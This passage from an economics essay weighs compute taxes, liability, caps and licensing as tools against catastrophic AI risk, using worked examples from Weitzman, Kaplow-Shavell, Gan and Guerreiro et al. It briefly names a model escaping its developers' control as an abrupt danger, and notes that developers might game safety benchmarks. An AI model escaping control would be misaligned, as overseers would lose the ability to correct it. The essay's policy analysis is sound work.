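$10 billion × (C / 10²⁷)².

Nobody has measured how risk really grows with compute, and it may jump at some point instead of following a smooth curve.

Another weakness of any tax on FLOP is that a developer can lower its bill only by using fewer FLOP. If it halves the risk with better security, it still pays the full amount. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, where the fee for government indemnity depended on a plant's maximum output, so running the plant more carefully did not reduce the fee. Faivre and Cen discuss tax reductions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. Someone would also have to judge which models were safer, a difficulty that a licensing regulator shares.

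### A formula for taxing large runs

Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, worked out a formula for a tax on large training runs at a hackathon organised by the AI safety group Apart Research. They wanted to make general-purpose models expensive without burdening narrow ones, such as those that read medical scans. Proposals to tax data are at least 15 years old, according to Marquette Today's *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but a simple charge per byte would hit medical research hard. Sammet and Wale therefore multiply the amount of data by the size of the model. In its simplest form, their formula is

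Tax = Φ(P, D₂) − Φ(P, D₁), where Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − cap, 0).

P is the number of parameters, D₁ is the data (in bytes) used to train the model before the run, and D₂ is the data used by the end of it. The constant γ sets the rate and varies with the type of data. The cap is an allowance that exempts small models.

They set γ so that the tax on OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and, by their count, 45 terabytes of text, would be $1 billion, or 200 times its training cost. With no allowance, this makes γ about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. The tax on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then be 73 cents.

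It is also close to a FLOP tax. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token comes to about 1.5 operations per parameter per byte. Their value of γ is therefore equivalent to about $85 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model from the first section, with one trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens (240 terabytes), would owe about $30 billion.

That result depends heavily on what counts as training data. The 45 terabytes were the raw text that OpenAI collected, most of which it filtered out before training. Faivre and Cen put GPT-3's training data at about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte. For GPT-3 to still owe $1 billion, γ would have to be about 45 times higher, and the trillion-parameter model would then owe $1.4 trillion. A law would need to define training data carefully, and it may be simpler to tax FLOP directly.

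Because of the subtraction in the formula, a developer that trains on half the data, stops, and later trains on the rest pays the same total as for one long run. This works only if D₂ includes all the earlier data. Sammet and Wale define D₂ as the data used "in this instance", though they say elsewhere that earlier data must count. Under a literal reading of their definition, a company that trained GPT-3 on one more terabyte would get a refund of $978 million. With the earlier data included, it would owe $22 million.

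A reader who commented on the proposal raised a more basic objection. Each motorist adds about the same harm per litre of petrol, but the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than those that follow. Under the formula, a company that trained a copy of GPT-3 today would owe $1 billion even though it added almost no danger. The commenter suggested taxing only models close to the current frontier, but thought it more practical to require permission from an international body, because perhaps only 20 companies could advance the frontier. A tax is most useful when an authority has too many polluters to study one by one. A licensing agency could study 20 companies, though it would still have to know which of their training runs to refuse.

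### Paying before the run or after the harm

Companies normally settle their taxes after the taxed activity, which would be too late for a dangerous training run. Mowshowitz notes that AI threats may develop much faster than a tax authority can act. The developer could instead declare the planned compute and pay a deposit before it starts, then settle the difference at the end. If it stopped a run of 10²⁷ FLOP halfway, it would get back $5 billion of its $10 billion deposit. The developer might find something alarming in the half-trained model, and without a refund it would save no tax by stopping.

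Under liability, by contrast, a company pays only if it does harm, so nobody has to agree on the probability of harm beforehand. LawAI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argues that large costs charged in advance depend on a strong consensus about the size of the risk, while liability scales with the risk automatically. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in a commentary for LawAI, doubts that anyone can tell how much a particular action by an AI company adds to the risk, as a tax requires, but thinks that people could often trace an actual harm to a particular system and its developer.

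The argument for relying on lawsuits is strong for ordinary harms, but it fails for the largest ones because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion trains a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. Its expected liability would be only $50 million, compared with a tax of $10 billion. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed the people who might sue, the developer would pay nothing.

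Compulsory insurance helps only a little. No insurer could cover $100 trillion, which is close to a year of the world's economic output. If a group of insurers covered $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 million, or 1 percent of the expected harm.

Weil offers a better answer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He would let people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic, and courts would add punitive damages for the worse outcome the company had risked. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the rest of his plan, which includes strict liability (victims need not prove negligence) and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

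Whether punitive damages can replace the tax depends on how often near-disasters happen. The company can't pay more than $500 billion. To face an expected cost of $10 billion, it must therefore have at least a

$10 billion ÷ $500 billion = 2 percent

chance of causing a near-disaster and losing everything in court. That is 200 times the chance of the catastrophe itself. Accidents with weak or careless systems may well give that much warning. A model that behaved well until it was able to do serious damage would give none, and that is the case in which a charge in advance is most valuable.

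Liability also does little to encourage safety research, because the results benefit every developer and each would rather someone else paid for it. Another LawAI post concedes this, although its author wants liability at the centre of AI policy. A training tax alone would not lead a company to do the research either, but the government could use some of the revenue to fund it.

### The case for using the tax system

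Faivre and Cen base their case for AI taxes largely on practical advantages. Tax authorities already assess companies, collect money and audit accounts, while AI regulators are still short of staff and reliable tests. Companies have accountants who know how to comply, so a small company wouldn't need a new compliance department. A tax can also influence behaviour without rules on model design. A developer that paid $10 per 10¹⁸ FLOP could choose its own methods without official approval.

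A tax on profits or electricity would be easier to administer than a tax on training compute. A tax authority can check profits against a company's accounts and electricity against the utility's bills. It has never had to count training FLOP, and it would need engineers to decide which of a company's computations were for training and which were for serving customers. A compute tax would therefore require much of the same technical work as a licence, though the authority wouldn't have to judge a safety case.

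Their political argument is specific to the United States. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, which gives a tax a real advantage over a licensing bill. However, the president can still veto the tax, and senators can strike a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A tax high enough to stop nearly all large training runs would raise very little money, and its opponents might challenge it on that ground.

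Faivre and Cen do not recommend a FLOP tax against catastrophic risk. They worry that companies would restructure to stay just below any threshold in compute or model size. They suggest taxes on excess profits as a possible alternative, but admit that these don't put a price on any particular harm. Gordon and Patel explain that a tax on a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment that produced it, which makes the tax attractive for raising revenue but useless for discouraging a training run.

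Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax could, among other drawbacks, slow innovation, drive companies abroad, and end up with exemptions written by industry lobbyists. The tax is supposed to match the harm from training, but that harm is hard to estimate, and they call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative. They also warn that a company may feel entitled to carry on because it has paid the tax. If the rate is right, this isn't a problem, since a training run that is worth more than all its costs should go ahead. But if the rate is ten times too low, the developer trains a model it should have abandoned, and the tax gives the government no power to stop it. Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes should complement other controls on AI, not replace them.

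## The efficiency case for a tax, and when it fails under uncertainty

If a government knew exactly what training was worth to developers and how much it harmed everyone else, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) starts from this equivalence and adds that setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. The usual efficiency argument for a tax instead concerns how developers divide a reduction in training among themselves.

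### Why a tax costs less than equal cuts

Suppose two labs must cut their training compute by 10 units between them, where a unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. Each lab gives up its least valuable training first, so every further unit costs it more. After a cut of r units, the next unit costs Lab A $r billion per unit and costs Lab B $4r billion. The total cost of a cut is therefore r²/2 for A and 2r² for B. If each lab cuts 5 units, the cost is

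5²/2 + 2 × 5² = 12.5 + 50 = $62.5 billion.

At that point Lab B is giving up training worth $20 billion a unit and Lab A only $5 billion, so it would be cheaper for A to cut more and B less. That stays true until their marginal costs are equal. A tax of $8 billion per unit (or $80 per 10¹⁸ FLOP) gets them there, because each lab cuts until the next unit would cost it more than the tax. A cuts 8 units and B cuts 2, at a cost of

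8²/2 + 2 × 2² = 32 + 8 = $40 billion.

The tax payments don't count in this total, since the government receives what the labs pay.

A regulator that knew both cost curves could simply order cuts of 8 and 2. But if it mixed up the labs and ordered 2 from A and 8 from B, the cost would be $130 billion. Under the tax, the government doesn't need to know which lab is which. It does need a good idea of their combined costs, because a tax of $6 billion would produce a total cut of only 7.5 units. (A market in permits would lead to the same division as the tax.)

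### Is one unit of compute as harmful as another?

This argument assumes that a unit of compute does the same harm whoever uses it. That is true of carbon dioxide, since a tonne from Texas warms the planet as much as a tonne from Poland. But one run of 10²⁷ FLOP may produce a model that none of ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could. In the earlier example where risk grows with the square of compute, the ten smaller runs together are only a tenth as dangerous as the large one.

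Suppose each lab in the example had planned a single run of 10 units. Equal cuts leave two runs of 5 units, while the tax leaves one of 2 and one of 8. If a run of x units does expected harm of kx² billion dollars, the harm is 50k after equal cuts and 68k under the tax. The tax saves $22.5 billion in costs but adds 18k in harm, so equal cuts are better if k is more than 1.25. If a 10-unit run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, k is only 0.1, and the tax is still much better. Equal cuts become better when that chance rises above about 1 in 800.

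A tax rate that rose with the size of the run would correct the problem, but letting labs trade shares of a fixed compute total would not, because labs could also move compute from small runs into large ones. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to this case and finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

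*Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator that knows the average harm per unit but not how it varies between heavy and light users. The regulator can choose any price schedule and judges each one by the worst pattern of harm that could be true. If heavy users might do more harm per unit, the best policy is to cap each user's consumption and charge nothing below the cap, because in the worst case the heaviest users do all the harm and restricting anyone else gains nothing. If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm.

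Large training runs probably do more harm per FLOP than small ones, so Kang's result favours a ceiling, which is roughly what a ban above a compute threshold would be. The result doesn't transfer perfectly, because Kang models a market with a great many users, each with a constant harm per unit, while frontier training has a handful of developers. Kang also assumes that the regulator knows the average harm, which no AI regulator does, and that it plans for the worst case. A regulator with some evidence about who does the harm could use that evidence instead, though Kang notes that the best schedule might then be complicated.

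### Weitzman's result

Even if every unit of training were equally harmful, the government would not know what training was worth to developers, so a tax and a cap would each miss the ideal amount. Weitzman asked which mistake does less harm. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes would recruit the cheapest ones, but if too few turned up the rescue would fail, so it's better to order the number needed.

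His paper deals with producing a good such as clean air. The same result for a harmful activity takes only a few lines. Let x be the amount of training above or below the government's target, which it sets where the expected marginal benefit to developers equals the marginal damage to others. If both equal p at the target, then

marginal benefit = p + e − cx

marginal damage = p + dx.

Here c measures how quickly the benefit of another unit falls, and d measures how quickly the damage from another unit rises. The shock e is something developers know and the government doesn't, such as a new training method that makes compute more valuable. It averages zero and has variance s².

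With a cap at the target, x is zero whatever the shock. With a tax of p, developers train until their marginal benefit equals the tax:

p + e − cx = p, so x = e/c.

The tax therefore leads to e/c more units than the cap. Those units bring developers a benefit of px + ex − cx²/2 and do damage of px + dx²/2. The difference is

ex − (c + d)x²/2,

and substituting e/c for x gives e²(c − d)/(2c²). Since the average of e² is s², the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

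s²(c − d)/(2c²).

The tax is better when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal damage rises, and the cap is better when the reverse is true.

If c = 2 and s² = 4, with money in billions of dollars, the shock might be +2 or −2 with equal probability. Under the tax, developers would then train one unit more or one unit less than the target. When d = 1, the tax is better by 4 × 1/8 = $0.5 billion. When d = 6, the formula gives 4 × (−4)/8 = −2, so the cap is better by $2 billion. The ideal response to a shock is e/(c + d), where the two curves cross. For a shock of +2, that is two-thirds of a unit when d = 1 and a quarter of a unit when d = 6. Training rises by one unit under the tax in both cases and doesn't change under the cap, so the tax is closer to the ideal when d = 1 and the cap is closer when d = 6.

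Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula. If marginal damage turns out higher or lower than expected, for reasons unrelated to e, the tax and the cap are equally wrong on average. So the tenfold disagreements about the chance of disaster are not, by themselves, a reason to choose one instrument over the other.

However, if c were 0.5 instead of 2, and d were 1, the cap would be better than the tax by $4 billion, because a shock of 2 would then move training by four units. A low c may be more realistic for AI, since the developer in the last section that expected a profit of $30 billion either did the whole run or cancelled it, depending on the tax rate. Weitzman also showed that uncertainty about c favours the cap, and nobody has yet seen how developers respond to a training tax. With c = 2 and d = 1, the tax loses its advantage once the typical error in predicting developers'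 response is as large as the response itself.

Having several developers helps the tax, because their individual shocks partly cancel out. For n similar labs with separate quotas, Weitzman's formula in effect replaces d with

d × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where ρ is the correlation between their shocks. With five labs and unrelated shocks, a d of 6 becomes 1.2, and the tax is better by $0.4 billion. But frontier labs buy similar chips, use similar methods and sell to similar customers. If ρ is 0.8, the cap is better by about $1.5 billion.

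### If danger jumps at a threshold

Weitzman thought quantity limits were especially useful where damage changes abruptly, for instance at the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. The damage from AI could also change abruptly, because a model might be able to design a dangerous virus, or to escape its developers' control, when a slightly weaker model could do neither.

Suppose each unit of training does the same harm (so d = 0), except that going more than half a unit over the target adds an expected loss of $20 billion. Without this added loss, the tax would be better by $1 billion. But the tax leads developers to train a full unit over the target half the time, which adds $10 billion in expected losses. The cap is therefore better by $9 billion.

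This assumes that the government knows roughly where the jump is. If it could equally well be anywhere from 10 units below the target to 10 units above, each extra unit in that range has a 1-in-20 chance of crossing it and adds the same $1 billion in expected damage. The government can raise the tax by $1 billion per unit, and the tax is again better than the cap by $1 billion. So a jump justifies a cap only if officials have enough evidence about its location for expected damage to rise steeply near the target.

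Nobody seems to have measured whether the danger from AI rises smoothly or suddenly as training compute increases. It might rise suddenly because many dangerous tasks have several steps, and a model that fails at one of them can't complete the task. A model that can do AI research could also lead to much more capable models soon afterwards. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability, so two labs may reach the same dangerous ability with very different amounts of it. Different dangers may also appear at different levels of compute, which would make the total danger rise more gradually. The case for a cap based on a sudden rise is plausible, but it rests on judgment.

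Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman compared a cap with an unnecessarily crude tax. He assumed a single rate even though the harm from each unit varied. A government could instead make the marginal rate follow the harm. With d = 6, it would charge p + 6x for the next unit, and developers would train until

p + e − 2x = p + 6x, so x = e/8.

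That is the ideal response, and it beats the cap by $0.25 billion in the case where the flat tax was $2 billion worse than the cap. With d = 1, a rising rate beats the cap by about $0.67 billion, and the flat tax beats it by $0.5 billion. Kaplow and Shavell add that if the government is unsure of the harm, the rate can follow the expected harm instead.

This is a strong objection where the harm depends on the size of each run. Where it depends on the total training by all labs, each lab's tax rate would have to depend on how much the others trained. Weitzman doubted that such rules could work, because each producer controls only its own output. The objection is also much weaker where harm jumps to catastrophe at a known threshold. The right charge for crossing it could be more than any company could pay, and the tax would then amount to a ban. (Kang's model treats forbidden quantities this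 way, as having an infinite price.) Kaplow and Shavell also suggest changing the rate once the government learns that it is wrong, but that would be too late after a catastrophe.

### When profit and danger rise together

The argument so far assumes that the shock to developers' benefits is unrelated to the damage. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) examines the case where the two are correlated. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) recounts Stavins's example of ozone pollution. Sunshine helps ozone form, which makes ozone more expensive to control, and also draws people outdoors, where they breathe more of it. A tax would therefore allow more pollution on the days when it did the most harm.

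A better training method could have a similar effect. It makes each FLOP more profitable, and if the resulting model is more capable, each FLOP is also more dangerous. Suppose a shock of e to marginal benefit adds φe to marginal damage. Under the tax, developers respond with e/c more units, which now do additional damage of φe²/c. On average that is φs²/c, so the advantage of the tax becomes

s²(c − d)/(2c²) − φs²/c.

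The tax is then better only if d/c is less than 1 − 2φ, which is the condition that Karp and Traeger give. With c = 2 and s² = 4, the advantage of the tax in billions of dollars is:

| φ | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −4 |

If φ is above 0.5, the cap is better even when marginal damage doesn't rise with the amount of training. If φ is 1, the ideal amount of training stays the same when methods improve. If φ is above 1, the government should allow less training as methods improve, so a fixed FLOP cap would be too high.

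Not every shock works this way. A rush of new customers makes training more profitable without making the model more dangerous, so φ would be close to zero. A method that made models more reliable could raise profits and reduce the danger, in which case φ would be negative. The correct instrument therefore depends partly on whether the shocks come mostly from better methods or from higher demand.

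In climate policy, economists have generally favoured carbon taxes because one year's emissions hardly change the marginal damage from carbon dioxide. Karp and Traeger accept that premise but dispute the conclusion, because a clean technology that turns out cheaper than expected will stay cheap, which reduces future emissions and therefore the damage from a tonne emitted today. For some plausible values in their model, a cap is better than a tax. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* likewise finds that harm that builds up over a long time tends to favour taxes, but that persistent shocks and slowly fading harm shift the balance back towards caps. A new method of training AI models is a persistent shock, since other labs can learn it and will retain the knowledge.

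### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's idea to current proposals for pacing AI. One type of rule caps the hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Another, suggested by Lifland and colleagues, fixes the shares of compute that a lab gives to customers, safety research and capability research. The regulator doesn't know how much protection safety research provides.

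A ceiling keeps the risk within a limit, but if safety research goes badly, the lab has to wait longer before it can build a stronger model. With fixed shares, new capabilities arrive on the same dates however the research goes, but the risk varies. A flat tax on training would guarantee neither a limit on risk nor the dates.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The ceiling, about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, delays the end by 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute always ends the period at month 30. If the safety research turns out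 to be useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab only spends longer operating dangerous models.

A regulator would like to guarantee both a ceiling on hazard and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab would have to halve it 5.8 times. In the central case, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its compute into safety research, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, no policy can guarantee both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

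Gan proposes a policy that comes fairly close to this limit. The lab uses all its compute for safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy fulfils both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the central case. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central case. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and receive nothing for the first 30 months.

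The low risk depends on the whole policy, not just the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

These figures also depend on assumed inputs, so the paper is more useful for its reasoning than for its percentages. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year of permissible delay are judgments by Lifland and colleagues. They also guessed that a good safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 percent, and Gan used that guess to set the productivity of safety research. The steep rise in danger, which puts three-quarters of the full-speed risk in the last three months, is Gan's own assumption. Gan also assumes that labs obey the rule and that outside assessors can measure the hazard, which nobody can do yet.

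Its year-long deadline represents the time a rival would need to catch up, so delay has a threshold too. A regulator that worries more about crossing a dangerous level of capability should fix the level of risk, and one that worries more about losing the lead should fix the date. Evidence about how productive safety research is would ease this tradeoff. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the central case, the lab could meet both the risk target and the deadline by starting with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

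## Private beliefs, learning and irreversible harm

Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps depends on developers knowing things about the value of training that the government doesn't. The two sides may also disagree about the danger, even if neither is hiding evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threats from AI, while Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner, thinks such fears are overblown. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is more optimistic than society, with a regulator that doesn't know by how much. They find that a flat-rate tax per user generally falls short of the first best, the outcome a fully informed planner would choose, but that compulsory testing followed by an approval decision achieves it.

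### Two periods and an optimistic developer

In their model, one developer has finished an AI system that everyone in the population might use. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or beta test it with a limited number of people. The test may produce information about how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, and withdrawal ends the harm.

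The developer is a monopolist and charges users everything the system is worth to them. Using the system also harms other people, for instance through fraud or political polarisation, and the total harm is proportional to the number of users. The developer expects less harm than society does. They disagree because their outlooks differ, so they can't settle it by sharing information.

A test on μ users produces information with probability

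π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result. Since α is less than 1, the first users teach the most.

Suppose 100 million people would each pay $100 per period for the system. The harm to others is $20 per user if the system is fairly safe and $380 if it isn't. Society thinks the two cases equally likely, so it expects $200 of harm and a net loss of $100 for each user. Let α be ½ and κ the whole population, so that a test on a share m of the population has a √m chance of producing a result. Assume also that a result settles the matter for everyone. (In the original model, some doubt remains.)

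A good result would allow a release worth $80 per person in the second period. Society gives that a 50 percent chance, so it values a result at $40 per person. If both periods count equally, the expected net benefit of the test, per person in the population, is

40√m − 100m.

This is highest when √m = 40/200 = 0.2, or m = 4 percent. The best policy for society is therefore to test the system on 4 million people, which has a one-in-five chance of producing a result, and not to release it if there is no result. The expected net benefit is $4 per person, or $400 million in all. A developer that suffers none of the harm and faces no regulation would release the system to all 100 million people immediately.

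### Why taxes fall short

The government could wait and charge the developer for the harm that occurs. If the developer also thinks the two cases equally likely, its expected profit after the charge equals society's expected net benefit, so it tests on 4 million people. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this holds generally when beliefs agree, provided the developer can pay the charge.

Now suppose the developer is 90 percent confident that the system is safe. It expects to pay

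0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $380 = $56 per user,

which is less than the price of $100, so it releases the system to everyone. The charge matches the harm exactly but doesn't deter the developer, because the developer doesn't expect to pay much. Even a mild optimist, with 60 percent confidence, would test on 14 million people instead of 4 million.

A tax charged in advance avoids this problem because it is based on society's estimate of the harm. The regulator would charge $200 per user in the first period. In the second, it would charge $20 after a good result, $380 after a bad one and $200 if there was no result. The second-period tax works here whatever the developer believes, because the developer releases the system only after a good result. If the developer also suffers from the harm, the ideal tax needs a correction for the developer's view of its own suffering, but this correction is small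 because the developer is only one of 100 million victims.

The first-period tax works less well. After paying it, the developer loses $100 on each test user, the same as society's expected loss. But the 90 percent optimist values a result at 0.9 × $80 = $72 per person, compared with society's $40. It therefore chooses √m = 72/200 = 0.36 and tests on 13 million people.

The regulator can correct this with an extra tax that offsets the developer's higher hopes. For a test on 4 million people, the extra tax would be

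0.2 × 100 million × ($72 − $40) = $640 million,

on top of the basic tax of $800 million. If the regulator adjusts the extra tax in the same way for other test sizes, the developer will choose 4 million.

To set the extra tax, though, the regulator has to know that the developer is 90 percent confident. If the regulator asks, the developer can claim to be as worried as everyone else and save $640 million on the same test. An auditor can't check that claim the way it can check a count of users or FLOP.

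Guerreiro and colleagues then look for the best tax that charges every developer the same rate per user. In the second period, the rate is zero if release would benefit society, and otherwise it equals the whole price. In the example, the tax is zero after a good result and $100 per user in all other cases. In the model, a developer left with no profit doesn't release the system, so the regulator is in effect approving or refusing the release. The tax raises no money, because either the rate is zero or there are no sales.

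In the first period, a single rate has to suit developers with different beliefs. Suppose half are cautious and share society's view, while the other half are optimists who are 90 percent confident. To get every developer to test on 4 million people, the rate would have to be $225 per user for the cautious developers and $325 for the optimists. The best single rate is about $289, at which the cautious developers test on 1.7 million people and the optimists on 5.7 million. The average net benefit is then $370 million, or 92 percent of the maximum.

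That loss is modest, but it grows with the range of beliefs. If society saw a 10 percent chance that the system was safe, and half of developers agreed while the other half were certain it was safe, the best single rate would achieve 60 percent of the maximum.

### Testing and approval

Instead of taxing the test, the regulator can limit it to 4 million users. Every developer at least as optimistic as society wants a test of that size or larger, so they all choose exactly 4 million, and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. In the second period, the regulator approves the release after a good result and refuses it otherwise, which secures the full $400 million. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might run a smaller test, and an upper limit would not make it run a larger one.

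A more complicated tax could do the same. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one in their appendix. It charges nothing if the developer tests on the right number of people. For any other number, it takes all the developer's revenue plus whatever the developer hoped to gain from the result. A regulator that can't observe that expected gain could set the penalty high enough to deter even the most optimistic developer. So the earlier finding counts against a flat rate per user, but not against every tax. But the regulator needs to know the right test size to design the penalty, and with that knowledge it could set the limit directly.

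The approval rule still works when the developer can't pay for the harm, and when users overlook harm to themselves. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), reached the same main conclusions but assumed that the developer suffered as much from the harm as a household does. The 2026 version allows for an unaffected developer, covers irreversible releases, and discusses when taxes work well. Charges for actual harm are effective if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and the government can enforce payment.

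### From releasing a model to training one

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. Their conclusion could therefore be wrong if the developer is the better judge. The table shows the expected net benefit, over both periods, with a developer that is 90 percent confident:

| Policy | If society's 50 percent is right | If the developer's 90 percent is right |
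|---|---|---|
| Charge for actual harm | −$6.0 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Tax in advance, without the extra tax | $0.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Test on 4 million people, then approval | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

Compared with the charge for actual harm, approval gains $6.4 billion if society is right and loses $10 billion if the developer is right. The tax in advance falls between them because the developer's confidence still affects the size of the test. A regulator that doubts its own estimate could also allow a larger test. However, the case for approval depends on the regulator judging the danger better than the developer does.

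The theoretical model also concerns release, where a test on 4 percent of the population does 4 percent of the harm. A frontier AI model can do harm with hardly any users, as in the Hugging Face attack or after a theft. The nearest equivalent to a beta test before a large training run is to test a smaller model, or a checkpoint from early in the run. This is probably safer, but the smaller model or checkpoint may lack the ability that would make the finished model dangerous. The test would then be less informative than a beta test is in the theoretical model.

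The single developer also doesn't have to worry about a rival finishing first. With several developers, that worry might make each unwilling to wait for its own test results.

The argument for an upper limit carries over better. A developer that underestimates the danger will tend to want a larger training run than the regulator does, and the regulator can enforce a limit on FLOP without knowing why the developer wants more. This favours a training licence over lawsuits after the event. It is a weaker argument against a training tax, because the developer pays the tax whatever it thinks of the risk. In the model, the tax fails because the developer overvalues what it will learn. That error would matter most for experimental runs, meant mainly to find out how to build the next AI system, and less for runs intended to produce something to sell.

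### When harm is irreversible

Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The regulator then approves the system if its expected benefit at least equals its expected harm. This simplification leaves out the option of waiting to learn more.

Suppose society becomes more confident in the system and now gives it an 80 percent chance of being safe. The expected harm is 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $380 = $92 per user, so release has an expected net benefit of $8 per user in each period, and the rule approves it. If nobody can withdraw the system afterwards, releasing it now is worth $16 over two periods. But suppose that research on similar systems will reveal within one period whether this one is safe. A regulator that waits can release it only if the news is good, which is worth

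0.8 × $80 = $64 per user.

The regulator gives up $8 now and avoids being stuck with a dangerous system. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses this idea to study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, and every sector could use it, but it may cause a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back.

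Every year without a disaster is a reason for optimism. The odds of disaster start at 0.25 (one to four) and fall by a factor of e^(−0.05t) after t quiet years. After 20 years they are

0.25 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.092,

a probability of 8.4 percent. More sectors should adopt the technology as the probability falls, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

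In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes an irreversible disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If damage instead stays constant, faster improvement speeds up the best rate of adoption, as an appendix to the working paper shows (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023). The dates come from assumed inputs and are only an illustration.

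Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this for a given sector is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the current probability of disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Q is the quality of the technology, which in this example equals the sector's yearly output when using it. The damage to society is δ times that output, and the part the firm bears is γ times that output. The discount rate is ρ, and g is the yearly improvement in the technology.

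With μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.04 and g = 0.026, the correct tax is 143 percent of output for a social-media firm with δ = 5 and γ = 1, and 18 percent for a manufacturer with δ = 2 and γ = 1.5. The sectors and their damage figures are invented, but the other values are from the paper. If each sector pays its own rate, both adopt the technology at the right time. The rates would need regular revision, because the correct tax falls as fear of a disaster recedes and rises as the technology improves. In this example, it initially falls by 1.4 percent a year.

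A uniform tax would delay both firms, but the social-media firm would still adopt first because it faces less harm itself, even though it would be better for society if it adopted last. In the model, a uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms.

A temporary ban on the riskiest sectors can correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The manufacturer could adopt it at any time, while the social-media firm would have to wait until a disaster seemed less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this type is better than no regulation, and they find that combining it with a uniform tax is better than using either alone. If firms in the most harmful sectors fear the technology least, the best uniform tax prevents every sector from adopting it until a certain date and then lets them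 all adopt it at once, which a ban could also do.

Acemoglu and Lensman are more favourable to taxes than Guerreiro and colleagues, largely because firms and the government in their model agree on the probability of disaster. The government in their model also knows how much damage each sector could do. In practice, a regulator may know that hospitals are riskier than restaurants without knowing how optimistic OpenAI's managers are, or it may know neither.

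The result is awkward to apply to training because a single frontier model can serve every sector. A training tax is the same whatever the model is used for, so it can't delay adoption in social media for longer than in manufacturing. A training licence can do so only if it sets conditions on how people may use the finished model. Sector-specific taxes and bans should apply when a model is used.

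### Learning by waiting and learning by use

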